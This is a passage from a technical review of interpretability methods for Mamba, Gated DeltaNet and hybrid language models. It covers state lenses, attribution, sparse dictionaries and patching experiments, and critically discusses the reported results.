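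$$g_T=r_T,\qquad g_t=r_t+g_{t+1}A_{t+1}$$

If every read has an effect of 1 and each step keeps 90% of the state, the totals for the last three tokens are 1, 1.9 and 2.71, starting from the final token and moving backwards. The totals grow because an earlier change can influence more reads. Wang and Reid built a simpler lens that uses only $r_t$, for comparison.

A state is read by multiplying it by *J*, which gives a vector in the coordinates of the final residual stream. The model's own last step then turns that vector into a ranking of the vocabulary. The same *J* is used for every text.

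The effect $r_t$ depends on the query at token *t*, but the lens uses one average for every text, so it reads a state roughly as an average passage of Wikipedia would. It may therefore miss a number that only a question about notice periods would retrieve. The fit also ignores any effect that takes more than 128 tokens to appear, while the user's question comes 48,000 tokens after clause 14.3. Finally, the lens returns a list of single tokens, so if "90" and "30" both rank highly, you can't tell from the list which is the notice period and which is, say, the payment term.

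Wang and Reid measured how much the derivatives vary from text to text, though in Mamba-2's residual stream rather than its states. Across 200 passages, the tables of derivatives had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 at the first layer and 0.54 at layer 56, so in the early layers the average table resembles few of the individual ones.

### Which concepts the lens recovers

Wang and Reid tested the lenses on 551 prompts in six families, taken from the original work on transformers. Each prompt has at least one known intermediate concept that the model might compute on the way to an answer. One prompt, for example, has the model name the country across the northern border of the Space Needle's home state, and the concept is Seattle. For each concept, they took the best rank it reached in any layer. The score is 1 if a lens always ranks the concept first in some layer, 0.5 if it always ranks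 it tenth, and 0 if it never ranks it in the top 100.

The table gives the results for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters. The scrambled control shuffles the entries of the state before applying the lens. The last column adds the two readouts after scaling them to the same length.

| Task | Residual stream | State | Scrambled state | Stream and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.021 | 0.679 |
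| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.056 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.164 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.049 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.022 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.040 | 0.714 |

The state lens beat the residual-stream lens on all six families. The scrambled control scored low, which shows that the result isn't just a product of having 63 layers in which to find a match. The exception is poetry, where the state lens scored only 0.101 and scrambled states scored almost half of that.

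On order of operations, the state lens scored 0.795 and the residual-stream Jacobian lens scored 0.460, but this gap overstates the state lens's advantage because a tuned lens scored 0.666 on the residual stream. The state lens still scored higher than the logit and tuned lenses in every family, and it kept its lead over the residual-stream Jacobian lens when Wang and Reid restricted both to the middle half of the layers.

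The other pure Mamba models showed a similar but smaller advantage, on five of the six families for Mamba-1 and one version of Mamba-3, and on four for the other version. These counts use whichever state lens did better on each family, which slightly favours the state. Nvidia's hybrid model, Nemotron 3.5, is closer to the long-context models in use. Adding the state improved its residual-stream readout on four of the six families, but the lens doesn't cover the model's KV cache.

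### How long a word stays readable

The lens can also track a concept across tokens. In the Space Needle prompt, the lens for the state at layer 28 ranked Seattle first from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, Seattle dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", and returned to first place only at the end. This fits the idea that the state stores a concept while the residual stream deals with the current word. But the answer, Canada, follows from the Space Needle being in Washington State, so Seattle may stay readable only because it is associated with the Space Needle, not because the answer depends on it.

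In a second, contrasting example, Mamba-2 correctly gave 5 as the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald. "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end but never entered the state lens's top 100. Wang and Reid chose both prompts as illustrations, so the examples don't show which pattern is more common.

They also ran a test that doesn't depend on hand-picked questions. The model reads a list of 80 words, made up of 20 countries, 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. After each word, the test counts how many of the words so far are among the lens's top five in at least one layer. Averaged over the last quarter of the list, the count was 7.5 for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2, 5.9 for Mamba-3 and 3.1 for Nemotron. Residual-stream lenses on two transformers gave 2.1 and 0.7, but these lenses don't read the transformers' KV caches.

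A more permissive method breaks the transformed state into a weighted sum of up to 25 word directions. It found about 18.6 of the words in Mamba-2 and 18.7 in Mamba-1. The count depends heavily on how many layers the lens covers. When the lens covered only a sample of Mamba-1's layers, the top-five method found 0.3 words instead of 7.5.

Seven out of 80 words is a low count, but it doesn't mean the model forgot the rest, because the test never prompts it to recall them. The saved results also give only the number of words, not which ones they were. They could be the last seven cities, which would make this another case of recency. Some could also be chance matches, because a model that has just read a run of cities predicts more cities and may rank a familiar one highly whether or not it was on the list. Counting the highly ranked cities that weren't on the list would show how often this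 happens.

### Whether the model uses what the lens shows

Testing a probe only on cases where the model is wrong is one way to look for readable information that plays no part in the answer. If the probe still does better than chance, the information was available to it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions that such a result doesn't explain the model's error, or even show that the information was missing from the model's output scores.

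Wang and Reid went further and edited the states. For every word, the lens also gives a direction in the state along which that word's score rises. Let *a* be the direction for the current concept and *b* the direction for the desired one, both with length one. Their most successful edit replaces the state *s* with

$$s'=s+|s\cdot a|\,(b-a)$$

The edit moves the state towards the new concept by the strength of the old one, $|s\cdot a|$. The absolute value matters because $s\cdot a$ can be negative, which would push the state away from the target. The edit was applied at every position of the prompt, in about half of the layers for the Mamba models.

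The edit was good at changing which word the model named. For example, after a prompt ending in "Name a country", an edit meant to replace Canada with Brazil counted as a success if Brazil entered the top five predictions. Editing only the states of Mamba-2 succeeded in 258 of 335 trials. Random edits of the same size never succeeded, and an earlier method that swaps the amounts of the two concepts succeeded once. The size of the edit contributed to the success rate, since limiting it to a small fixed fraction of the state reduced the successes to 49. Even so, the state directions clearly can influence the model's output.

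Getting the models to reason with the new concept was much harder. The experiment replaced the intermediate concept in 90 two-step questions and checked for the answer that would follow from the new one. For example, replacing Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name should produce "Isaac". Editing only the states gave the required answer in 16 cases for Mamba-3, 5 for Nemotron, 2 for Mamba-2 and 1 for Mamba-1. For each of the three Mamba models, one of those cases already counted as correct before any edit.

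Editing the residual stream as well reduced Mamba-3's successes from 16 to none. In 74 of the 90 cases, the model then output the new concept itself, such as "Newton". Without any edit, Mamba-2 answered only 25 of the 90 questions correctly and Mamba-3 only 27, so some edits may have failed because the models couldn't have answered the question for the new concept anyway.

Making "30" a likely next word would therefore not be enough to edit clause 14.3. The edits that Wang and Reid tested also act throughout the prompt, so they could disturb the answers to other questions.

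Deleting the readable content had even less effect. At each position in the middle half of Mamba-2's layers, Wang and Reid found up to ten word directions that best described the state and removed the part they described. The model still gave all 37 of the answers it had previously got right, so the words the lens found in the state weren't necessary for the answer here. The same information may have been elsewhere, such as in the residual stream, or the model may never have used that part of the state.

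## Attribution and dictionary methods that break the state into parts

A lens can list the words that a state makes more likely, but it doesn't show which input tokens led to them. Attribution methods address this by dividing credit for an output among the input tokens. Dictionary methods divide the state into patterns that recur across many texts. In both cases the parts should add up to the whole, but many different sets of parts could do that.

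### Hidden attention matrices

A linear-attention layer doesn't compute attention weights, but anyone who reruns the model can work them out. Replacing $S_{t-1}$ in the Mamba-2 update with its own formula, then $S_{t-2}$, and so on back to the first token, gives

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} w_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad w_{t,i}=\Big(\prod_{s=i+1}^{t}\alpha_s\Big)(q_t\cdot k_i)$$

The output is a weighted sum of past values, as in softmax attention. A token's weight is the match between its key and the current query, reduced by every gate applied since that token. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) derived the equivalent form for the original Mamba and called the table of weights a hidden attention matrix.

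These weights don't pass through a softmax, so they can be negative and needn't add up to one. The delta rule can be unrolled in the same way. In the earlier example, three tokens wrote 5, 3 and 10 at the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and reading with the key (1, 0) then returned 7.76. That number splits into

$$0.64\times5-0.48\times3+0.6\times10=7.76$$

The token that wrote 3 gets a negative weight, although its key is perpendicular to the query. The 3 was already in the state when a later token wrote 10, which made the correction for the 10 smaller, and that correction overlaps the key (1, 0). If the earlier token had written 0 instead of 3, the read would have returned 9.2.

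So the weights correctly predict the effect of changing a value while the keys and gates stay fixed, but changing a word in the contract changes all three. For example, a heading at token 30,000 might set a gate near zero and erase clause 14.3 from the state. The heading would then cause a wrong answer about the price rise, even though its own weight in the final read could be tiny. The weights also leave out the short convolution that Mamba applies before the recurrence and the gate and linear map it applies afterward, and later layers may ignore the result. Ali and colleagues acknowledge a warning from work on transformers, made in Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*.

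There are also many weights, because the original Mamba has a separate table for every channel, or 36,864 tables in Mamba-130M. For the 60,000-token contract, each table would hold 1.8 billion weights. Ali and colleagues average over the channels to get one table per layer, which lets positive and negative weights cancel. They then multiply the layers' tables together.

The method's output is still informative. A version that also uses gradients ranked the pixels of an image by relevance to a Mamba image classifier's answer. The classifier's average accuracy was 16.6% when pixels were blacked out from most to least relevant, and 39.6% in the reverse order. On school science questions, the method scored about the same for Mamba language models as an established method did for transformers of similar size.

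### Signed contributions in DeltaTrace

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, start from a change to the input. They hold the model's response *y* fixed and compare its probability under the original prompt $x_1$ with its probability under a reference prompt $x_0$. In the reference, an end-of-text token replaces every token whose contribution they want to know. The difference is

$$\Delta F=\sum_t\big[\log p(y_t\mid x_1,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid x_0,y_{<t})\big]$$

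The method divides $\Delta F$ among the replaced tokens, giving positive shares to tokens that supported the response and negative shares to tokens that opposed it. The shares add up to $\Delta F$, so an inspector could add the shares of the 40 tokens in clause 14.3 to get a score for the clause.

Ordinary gradients can't do this exactly, because they describe the effect of tiny changes and replacing a contract is a large one. Suppose a network only squares its input, and the input is 1 in the reference and 3 in the original. The output rises from 1 to 9, an increase of 8, but the slope at 3 is 6, which predicts an increase of 12. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two points, which is 4 and correctly predicts an increase of 8.

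When two quantities in a product change together, an attribution method needs a rule for dividing the change in the product between them. Suppose a gate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the number it multiplies in the state rises from 1 to 5. The product rises from 0.2 to 4, a change of 3.8. If the gate changes first, it accounts for 0.6 of this, and if it changes second, it accounts for 3.0. Averaging over the two orders attributes 1.8 to the gate and 2.0 to the state.

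In Gated DeltaNet, the old state, key, value, query and both gates can all change at once. The method works backwards from each read, assigning part of the contribution to the query and the rest to the state. At each earlier token, it adds the contribution from that token's own read to the contribution passed back from later states. It then divides the total among the previous state and the token's key, value and gates. It does this once in each of two opposite orders and averages the results. The heading that erased clause 14.3 would now receive some of the attribution, because the method includes the heading's effect on the gate.

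Liang and colleagues prove that the shares always add up to $\Delta F$, but this doesn't make the division unique. Averaging two orderings is a convention, and so is the choice of reference. The end-of-text token may be an awkward reference for a recurrent model, because gates can learn to clear the state when a document ends. Replacing the contract with text from an unrelated contract would be just as legitimate and would probably give different shares.

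They tested the method on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model with Gated DeltaNet layers, and compared it with FlashTrace, an earlier attribution method. The evidence columns below give the percentage of known evidence tokens that rank in the top 10%. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the selection must include every supporting fact but can cover 30% of the text. For the deletion score, they replaced tokens in order of rank and measured how quickly the response's probability fell, with lower scores being better.

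| Task | Evidence, FlashTrace | Evidence, DeltaTrace | Deletion, FlashTrace | Deletion, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up two keys | 52.9% | 71.9% | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Look up eight keys | 10.7% | 14.6% | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Eight values of one key | 22.3% | 26.4% | 0.251 | 0.221 |
| Follow a variable for two steps | 67.8% | 94.2% | 0.151 | 0.110 |
| HotpotQA | 58.3% | 95.8% | 0.215 | 0.147 |

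DeltaTrace found more of the evidence on all 11 tasks with known evidence and had the better deletion score on 9 of 13 tasks. I put more weight on the evidence results because the deletion test replaces tokens with the end-of-text token, which DeltaTrace also uses to define its reference.

The published scores don't separate contributions that passed through the model's recurrent states from those that passed through its KV cache. A high score for clause 14.3 therefore shows where in the text the support for the answer about the price rise came from, but not where the model stored it. The method could probably separate the two, since its contributions add up at every stage of the network. An inspector could then measure how much of the answer passed through a particular state at token 30,000.

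### Dictionary entries shaped like a write

A sparse autoencoder usually works on the residual stream, where each dictionary entry is a vector. The obvious extension is to flatten the state matrix into one long vector of 16,384 numbers. Young objects that an entry of this kind can mix up to 128 writes. WriteSAE instead restricts each entry to the shape of a single write, an outer product $p_ir_i^\top$ of a key-like vector and a value-like vector. It approximates a state as

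$$S_t\approx M+\sum_{i\in\text{top }32}a_i\,p_ir_i^\top$$

where *M* is the average state and the coefficients $a_i$ vary from state to state. Only the 32 largest coefficients count. Each entry takes 256 numbers to specify instead of 16,384.

Young trained dictionaries of 2,048 entries on states from Qwen3.5-0.8B as it read 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens each. Most of the analysis concerns one head in layer 9, where some entries have a recognisable trigger. One is active at punctuation next to list numerals, and another on pieces of newly introduced proper names. In the contract, the first might respond to "14.3", but it wouldn't show that the clause requires 90 days.

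The entries have the same shape as the model's writes, so Young could replace a write with an entry. At a given token, the test replaces the model's own write $\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$ with $a_ip_ir_i^\top$, using the entry with the largest coefficient, and lets the model continue. It then measures how far the next-token prediction has moved from the unedited one, using the KL divergence, which is zero if the two predictions are identical. For comparison, the test also deletes the write without replacing it and, separately, replaces it with a random entry at the same coefficient. The table gives the median divergences.

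| Model and layer | Positions | Learned entry | Deletion | Random entry | Entry beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 2,500 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

Across the three Qwen layers, the entry disturbed the prediction less than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The other active heads in layer 9 gave between 82.6% and 93.2%, so the result isn't specific to one head.

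Outperforming deletion is an easy test to pass, though. In the layer 9 head, the replacement still changed the model's top next-token prediction at about 40% of positions for a typical entry, compared with 63 to 70% for deletion. A stricter test would compare the entry with the head's average write.

The sizes of these effects are also hard to reconcile with another of Young's results. In the same head, deleting the contribution of a whole class of entries throughout 20 passages raised the model's loss by only 0.005 bits per token. If deleting a single write changes the top choice more than half the time, deleting many should raise the loss by more than that. The order of the three conditions is probably more reliable than the effect sizes.

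It is also unclear why the replacement works. Young calls entries that point in roughly the same direction as the model's own writes "registers" and the rest "bundles". Registers have an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with the writes, while the average for bundles is close to zero, so a bundle is nearly perpendicular to the write it replaces. Yet replacing a write with a bundle beats deleting it 89.0% of the time, compared with 91.4% for a register, a difference that could be chance. A bundle therefore can't work by copying the write. It may strengthen a pattern that earlier tokens had already put in the state, since the dictionary was trained on whole states rather than on writes.

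### A formula for the change in a token's score

Young also derived a formula for how much a small extra write would change the score of a particular next token. Suppose we add $\varepsilon\,pr^\top$ to the state at token $t_0$. If the keys and gates stay the same, each later step in Gated DeltaNet multiplies the difference between the edited and original states by $\alpha(I-\beta kk^\top)$.

If *p* is nearly perpendicular to the later keys, the factor in brackets leaves the difference almost unchanged, so only the gates matter. By token *t* they have shrunk it by

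$$G=\prod_{s=t_0+1}^{t}\alpha_s$$

Reading the difference with the query $q_t$ gives $\varepsilon\,G\,(p\cdot q_t)\,r$. The extra write therefore always pushes the head's output in the direction *r*, and the text determines only how hard. If that push reached the end of the network unchanged, the score of token *y* would change by

$$\Delta\ell_y\approx\varepsilon\,G\,(p\cdot q_t)\,(r\cdot u_y)$$

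where $u_y$ is the output embedding of *y*, the row of the model's last linear map that gives *y* its score. (The formula leaves out the projection that turns *r* into a residual-stream vector. Young's equations also switch between two orientations of the state, and this version puts the key side first throughout.) With $\varepsilon=1$, fifty gates of 0.99, a match of 0.5 with the query and a match of 2 with the output embedding, the score rises by about 0.61.

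Later layers transform the push, and the derivation absorbs their effect into *G*. The main text says that the formula has no fitted parameters and explains a median 98% of the variation in the measured changes ($R^2=0.98$). But according to the appendix, *G* comes from a least-squares fit, with one number for each combination of prompt, entry and token. With that much freedom, a high $R^2$ mainly shows that doubling the extra write roughly doubles its effect. It is much weaker evidence that the effect can be predicted from the gates, query and embedding alone.

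Other results support this reading. When Young used the formula to choose writes that should raise particular tokens' scores, the scores moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials. However, the predicted and measured sizes of the changes correlated at only 0.16, and $R^2$ was slightly below zero, which is worse than predicting the average change every time. The formula also failed in Mamba-2 and the larger Qwen3.5-4B, where $R^2$ was also just below zero. In the original head, it worked for the tokens the model ranked highest, but $R^2$ fell to about 0.05 by rank 50.

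### Steering through the state

To steer the model, Young wrote a chosen direction into the state at three consecutive tokens, at three times the strength of the model's own write. The model then generated 20 tokens. For target words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the target rose from 33.3% to 100%. The 300 trials used only 30 prompts, so they weren't independent. Targets that started much further down never appeared, and across all targets the rate rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. Doubling the strength lowered the overall rate to 16.7%. The same edit had no effect in Mamba-2.

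These trials show that writing to one head can change the model's output, but they don't test the dictionary, because the direction came from the target word's output embedding and not from the learned entries.

Two other experiments did use the entries. The first removed one entry's contribution at 150 positions where it was active, which lowered the log-probability of "space", the token it promotes most, by a median of 0.116. "Space" typically ranked around 68,000th before the removal, so the edit would hardly ever have affected the text. The second added the same entry at 150 positions where it wasn't active and found no significant effect.

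In Qwen3.5-4B, Young picked entries that were more active at sentence boundaries and amplified them during generation. Line breaks fell from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, averaged over 40 prompts. Amplifying random entries at twice the strength raised line breaks to 19.0. Young could not do the same for capitalised words in another head because no entry there responded much more to proper nouns than to other words. The successful edit changed a stylistic habit, but changing 90 days to 30 would require an entry for that specific fact, and nothing in these dictionaries resembles one.

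### Why the entries are partly arbitrary

Different writes can produce the same state, as the earlier example with overlapping keys showed. Training a dictionary narrows the possibilities by searching for entries that can reconstruct millions of states, using only a few entries for each, but the solution still isn't unique.

Young retrained the dictionary from different random starting points, and fewer than 1% of the entries had a close match in another run. The number of registers and bundles was fairly stable, varying by 4 to 12%. A count such as "this head has about 220 registers" therefore describes the model, or at least the model and the training method together, whereas a label such as "entry 1335 marks list numerals" applies to one training run. Only 316 of the 2,048 entries were ever active on held-out text.

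The dictionary for a head in Qwen3.5-4B reconstructed its states with a smaller error than the one for the 0.8-billion-parameter model, but its entries beat deletion in only 48% of 600 replacements, no better than chance. Young concludes that a dictionary can get better at rebuilding the state without getting better at matching individual writes, and suggests training dictionaries directly to match writes.

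Similarity to the model's own writes seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a successful replacement. The bundles in Qwen3.5-0.8B worked well with almost no similarity. A head in a DeltaNet model, which has no decay gate, produced six registers with a median similarity of 0.997, but its entries beat deletion only 48.3% of the time. Young's explanation is that without decay, accumulated history dominates the state, so the entries describe the average write instead of the current one.

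Alignment was also weaker in larger models. The median similarity for registers was 0.262 in the 0.8-billion-parameter model, 0.152 at 4 billion and 0.085 at 27 billion. The three measurements come from different layers and heads, so size may not be the only cause.

The special shape of the entries made almost no difference in the main Qwen head. WriteSAE beat deletion 91.3% of the time, compared with 91.4% for an ordinary dictionary trained on flattened states, whose reconstruction was then reduced to a single outer product. The shape did help in Mamba-2, where WriteSAE beat deletion 82.9% of the time and the ordinary dictionary 76.3%. Both methods were near chance in a head of RWKV-7, another recurrent model.

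### Comparing dictionaries for Mamba and Pythia

If dictionary entries reflect something real about language, models with different architectures might learn similar ones. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Mamba-130M and the transformer Pythia-70M. Its dictionaries describe the residual stream halfway up each model, so they cover what the layers have read out of memory rather than the states themselves.

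For each Mamba entry, they looked for the Pythia entry active on the most similar set of tokens, across 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They measured similarity by the Jaccard index, the number of tokens on which both entries were active divided by the number on which at least one was. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's entries aligned with a Pythia entry and take this as evidence that the two architectures learn nearly the same concepts.

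That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence. An entry counted as aligned if its best match scored above 0.35, and the highest score for any entry was 0.41, so even the best pair disagreed on most of the tokens where either was active. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the scores and concede that they have no random baseline. They badly need one, because two unrelated entries each active on 52% of tokens would score 0.35 by chance. Nearly all 12,288 scores fell between 0.35 and 0.41, a suspiciously narrow range for entries that supposedly represent thousands of different concepts. Checking how often the entries were active would show whether chance can explain the scores.

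The dictionaries also differed in size. Pythia's had 32,768 entries, so each of Mamba's had many candidates for a match, which raises the best score. Mamba's smaller dictionary may have to put unrelated patterns into one entry, which could make its entries look less clean. Nagaraj and colleagues describe a Mamba entry that responded to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters inside a Spanish word. Its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after a time in a table. They suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine such patterns, but acknowledge that the smaller dictionary could be responsible. They propose training dictionaries of equal relative size to test this.

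Another Mamba entry was active only at the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles. Nagaraj and colleagues think it triggers a reset of the model's state, but they didn't check whether the gates closed at that heading. If they are right, a similar entry active at a contract's section headings might explain why a model loses a clause.

### Memories with built-in parts

The arbitrariness of learned entries comes from looking for parts in a state after training. Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, avoid it by deciding in advance what each number in the memory means. They build on HiPPO, a 2020 method that helped to inspire modern state-space models. It treats the recent past of an input as a curve and stores the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates it:

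$$f(t-\tau)\approx\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}s_n(t)\,P_n(\tau)$$

Here *f* is the input, $\tau$ is how far back to look, and each $P_n$ is a fixed polynomial. If all moments in the window count equally, $s_0$ gives the average of the past and $s_1$ its overall trend. Later coefficients add finer detail. Anyone can plot what the memory contains by putting the coefficients into the formula.

A plain HiPPO memory can't choose what to remember, so Goffinet and colleagues propose five extensions that keep the coefficients readable. One of them, Salience HiPPO, multiplies the speed of the whole update by a number *g*(*t*) that depends on the input and the current memory:

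$$\dot s(t)=g(t)\,[A\,s(t)+b\,f(t)]$$

where *A* and *b* are fixed. This amounts to stretching time around important inputs and compressing it elsewhere. A plot of *g* shows which moments the model treated as important, and a further calculation gives the weight of every past moment in the current memory.

Another extension stores associations by giving each key an address between 0 and 1 and storing the values as a curve over those addresses. Writing a value sets the curve to that value at the key's address, but also disturbs the curve nearby. Interference between two facts is therefore visible as two addresses that are too close together, whereas in an ordinary state it is spread over the entire matrix. The other extensions represent interactions between pairs of past inputs, store the past at many timescales, and show which parts of the past matter for forecasts over different horizons.

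Each extension does well on the task it was designed for and worse on the other. Salience HiPPO scored 100% at copying the informative tokens from a noisy sequence, where single-layer baselines of similar size scored between 22.1% and 81.0%. The associative version scored 100% at recalling the value paired with a key, while the baselines stayed near chance (33%). Salience HiPPO scored 27.1% at recall, and the associative version scored 65.7% at copying.

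On real text, the readable memories did worse than Mamba. Goffinet and colleagues measured character-level perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text. Mamba scored 5.54, a plain HiPPO memory with a small network to read it scored 6.80, Salience HiPPO scored 7.52, and the associative version scored 20.41.

Knowing what the coefficients mean wouldn't be enough to find the notice period either. The curve describes how the model's internal numbers changed over time, so a person would still need a decoder to turn its height at token 12,000 into "90". A polynomial with 16 coefficients can also change direction at most 14 times, so one stretched evenly over the contract's 60,000 tokens would smooth away a 40-token clause, though a plot would make that loss easy to see.

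## Interventions that test what the state does

A probe can show that a model's state contains information, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers change internal quantities during a run and check whether the answer changes. The lens edits and write replacements described earlier did this mainly to validate a readout. The experiments below start from a task, such as looking up a phone number, and change gates, states or blocks of layers to find what the answer depends on.

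The two basic methods, removal and patching, can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Removal deletes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero. Patching, also called transplantation, replaces a quantity in one run with its value from a run on a slightly different prompt.

### Giving Mamba the question first

A recurrent model usually reads the supply contract before the user's question, so the question can't guide which details it keeps. If a question about the notice period comes first, the model only needs to store that period. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) put the question first to test whether a shortage of memory explains why Mamba models retrieve facts less reliably than transformers.

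Each prompt contains a person's name, a list of phonebook entries such as "John Doe: 3948874628", and then a request for that person's number. The test covered two Mamba-2 models, Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model with up to 200 entries and Mistral's Mamba-Codestral-7B with up to 500. An answer counted as correct only if all ten digits matched.

Each layer's state in these models consists of about a million values. At the rate Lindqvist and Orvieto measured in layers trained on recall, a state of that size could hold roughly 400,000 bits, so a ten-digit phone number, which takes 33 bits, should fit easily. Accuracy still fell steadily as the phonebook grew.

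Yarden and colleagues then put the word "target" in front of the requested entry and changed nothing else. On long phonebooks, this more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy, although accuracy still declined with length. The prompt had already named the person twice, so the added word only repeated, next to the number, information the model already had.

Without the flag, the model might still have stored the number but failed to retrieve it. To check, the researchers replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained probes to identify the requested person's profession from the state at later entries. The probes did better with the flag and succeeded in earlier layers, which suggests that the flag changes what the model stores. But each probe had 21 million weights, so it may detect traces too faint for the model to use.

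Patching provides the stronger evidence. Mamba-2's gate (the step size Δ) controls both writing to the state and forgetting. Yarden and colleagues ran the model on each prompt with and without the flag and saved the gates at the ten digits of the requested number. When they reran the unflagged prompt with the gates from the flagged run at those ten tokens, accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. The reverse substitution lowered accuracy on flagged prompts to the unflagged level.

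This rules out that the flag helps mainly by making the entry easier to find at the end, because the patched prompt contains no flag. Although the patch covers only ten tokens, it replaces 71,680 gate values, because the Nvidia model has 56 layers with 128 heads each.

Multiplying the same gates by a constant also worked. A large enough factor brought accuracy close to 100%, and a small one brought it close to zero. To see why a large factor helps, suppose a head has gates of 0.1 at every token and a decay constant of $A=-0.001$. It writes each digit at a strength of 0.1 and still keeps 82% of that write after 2,000 tokens. Raising the gate to 1 at the requested digits makes their writes ten times as strong, while the head still keeps 99.9% of its old state at each of those tokens. The requested number then stands out from the others. This intervention requires the experimenter to know where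 the number is, which the model had failed to identify.

### Why relevance reaches the gates late

Each layer computes its gates from the current token's vector. A digit in Jane Doe's entry opens the gates only if its vector indicates that the digit belongs to the requested person. The model needs several layers to connect the digit with the name a few tokens earlier, and that name with the one in the request, perhaps thousands of tokens earlier. If layer 15 is the first to establish that the digit matters, layer 5 has already written it to its own state at ordinary strength and can't redo the write. The flag shortens the process because the word "target" is only a few tokens away.

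Yarden and colleagues measured the delay with probes that distinguish the requested entry from the others. With the flag, the probes detected the difference in the token's vector within one or two layers. Without it, probe performance levelled off only after nearly ten layers. The gates took roughly another ten layers to reflect the difference fully. Some lag is unavoidable because essentially one linear layer computes the gates from the vector, so a linear probe can't find relevance in the gates before it can be found in the vector.

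Patching the gates in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on, showed that the gains came mostly from the early and middle layers. In some of those layers, the gates didn't yet reflect relevance in the unflagged run. Patching the tokens' whole vectors, which also changes what each layer writes and reads, produced a similar pattern. This suggests that the gates account for most of the failure.

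Linear probes could read relevance from the tokens' vectors throughout the range of layers where patching helped. In the earlier part of that range, the relevance signal was present but the gates didn't respond to it. The paper's summary, that the signal doesn't arrive in time for the gates to use it, is therefore only partly right, and better training might help without any change to the architecture. Yarden and colleagues suggest that training may reward local prediction too heavily, or that computing gates from the current token alone may be a basic limitation.

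In the contract example, the state may therefore lose clause 14.3 even if the question comes first. The clause's relevance could take even longer to emerge than that of a phonebook entry, where the name exactly matches the one in the request, because a user who asks whether a price rise was valid may not use any of the clause's wording.

### Encode and Address blocks in hybrid models

In a hybrid model, softmax layers can look up the clause in the KV cache, so it is less clear what the linear-attention layers contribute. Zeng and colleagues investigated this with a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", followed by a question about one of the keys. They used 100 prompts in each of three formats.

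Qwen3.5-9B has eight blocks of three Gated DeltaNet layers, with a softmax layer after each block. When Zeng and colleagues cut off the upper part of the network, the model could only guess among the eight values in the prompt's dictionary until they included layer 19, a softmax layer they call the reader. They then removed the attention output of each linear block in turn, and separately transplanted it between prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. A transplant succeeded if the model answered the other prompt's question.

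Two blocks stood out. The Encode block comes first in the network and preserves each token's identity for later layers. The Address block comes just before the reader and determines which dictionary entry the reader looks up. The table gives the ranges across the three prompt formats. Granite 4.0 7B has two Address blocks, which Zeng and colleagues removed and transplanted together.

| Model | Accuracy without Encode | Accuracy without Address | Answers redirected by Address transplant |
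|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 1–13% | 97–100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0–1% | 76–100% | 97–99% |
| Granite 4.0 1B | 0% | 0–1% | 92–100% |
| Granite 4.0 7B | 0% | 0–6% | 90–100% |

No other single block redirected any answers in these models.

Further tests showed that the Address block mainly shapes the reader's query. Zeng and colleagues recalculated the reader's attention using a query computed without the block, and the reader favoured the right entry in only about half of the prompts. When they instead used dictionary keys computed without the block, the reader favoured the right entry in every prompt.

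### Why removal and transplantation disagree

In Qwen3.5-9B, the Address block can redirect almost every answer, yet the model usually answers correctly without it. Removing the block disabled the reader, whose attention to the right entry fell from 83% to 6%, but softmax layers 23 and 27 then attended to that entry instead. Linear blocks after the Address block carry a weaker signal of which key the question asked about. When the Address block is present, its stronger signal overrides the weaker one, and all the readers use it.

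Removing a component tests whether the rest of the model can work without it. To test whether the component's content can determine the answer, researchers transplant different content into it and keep everything else the same. A model with backup components can still answer correctly after a component is removed, even if transplanting content into that component changes the answer to match.

The Encode block showed the opposite pattern. Removing it destroyed retrieval, but transplanting its output at the last token had no effect. Zeng and colleagues replaced the block with a fixed linear map that processes each token separately. Retrieval accuracy stayed at 100%, so the block doesn't need to combine information from different tokens for this task.

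Setting the block's attention outputs to zero raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 1,059, because the later layers no longer received anything like their usual input. A model in that condition fails at nearly everything, so its failure at retrieval is little evidence of where it stores facts.

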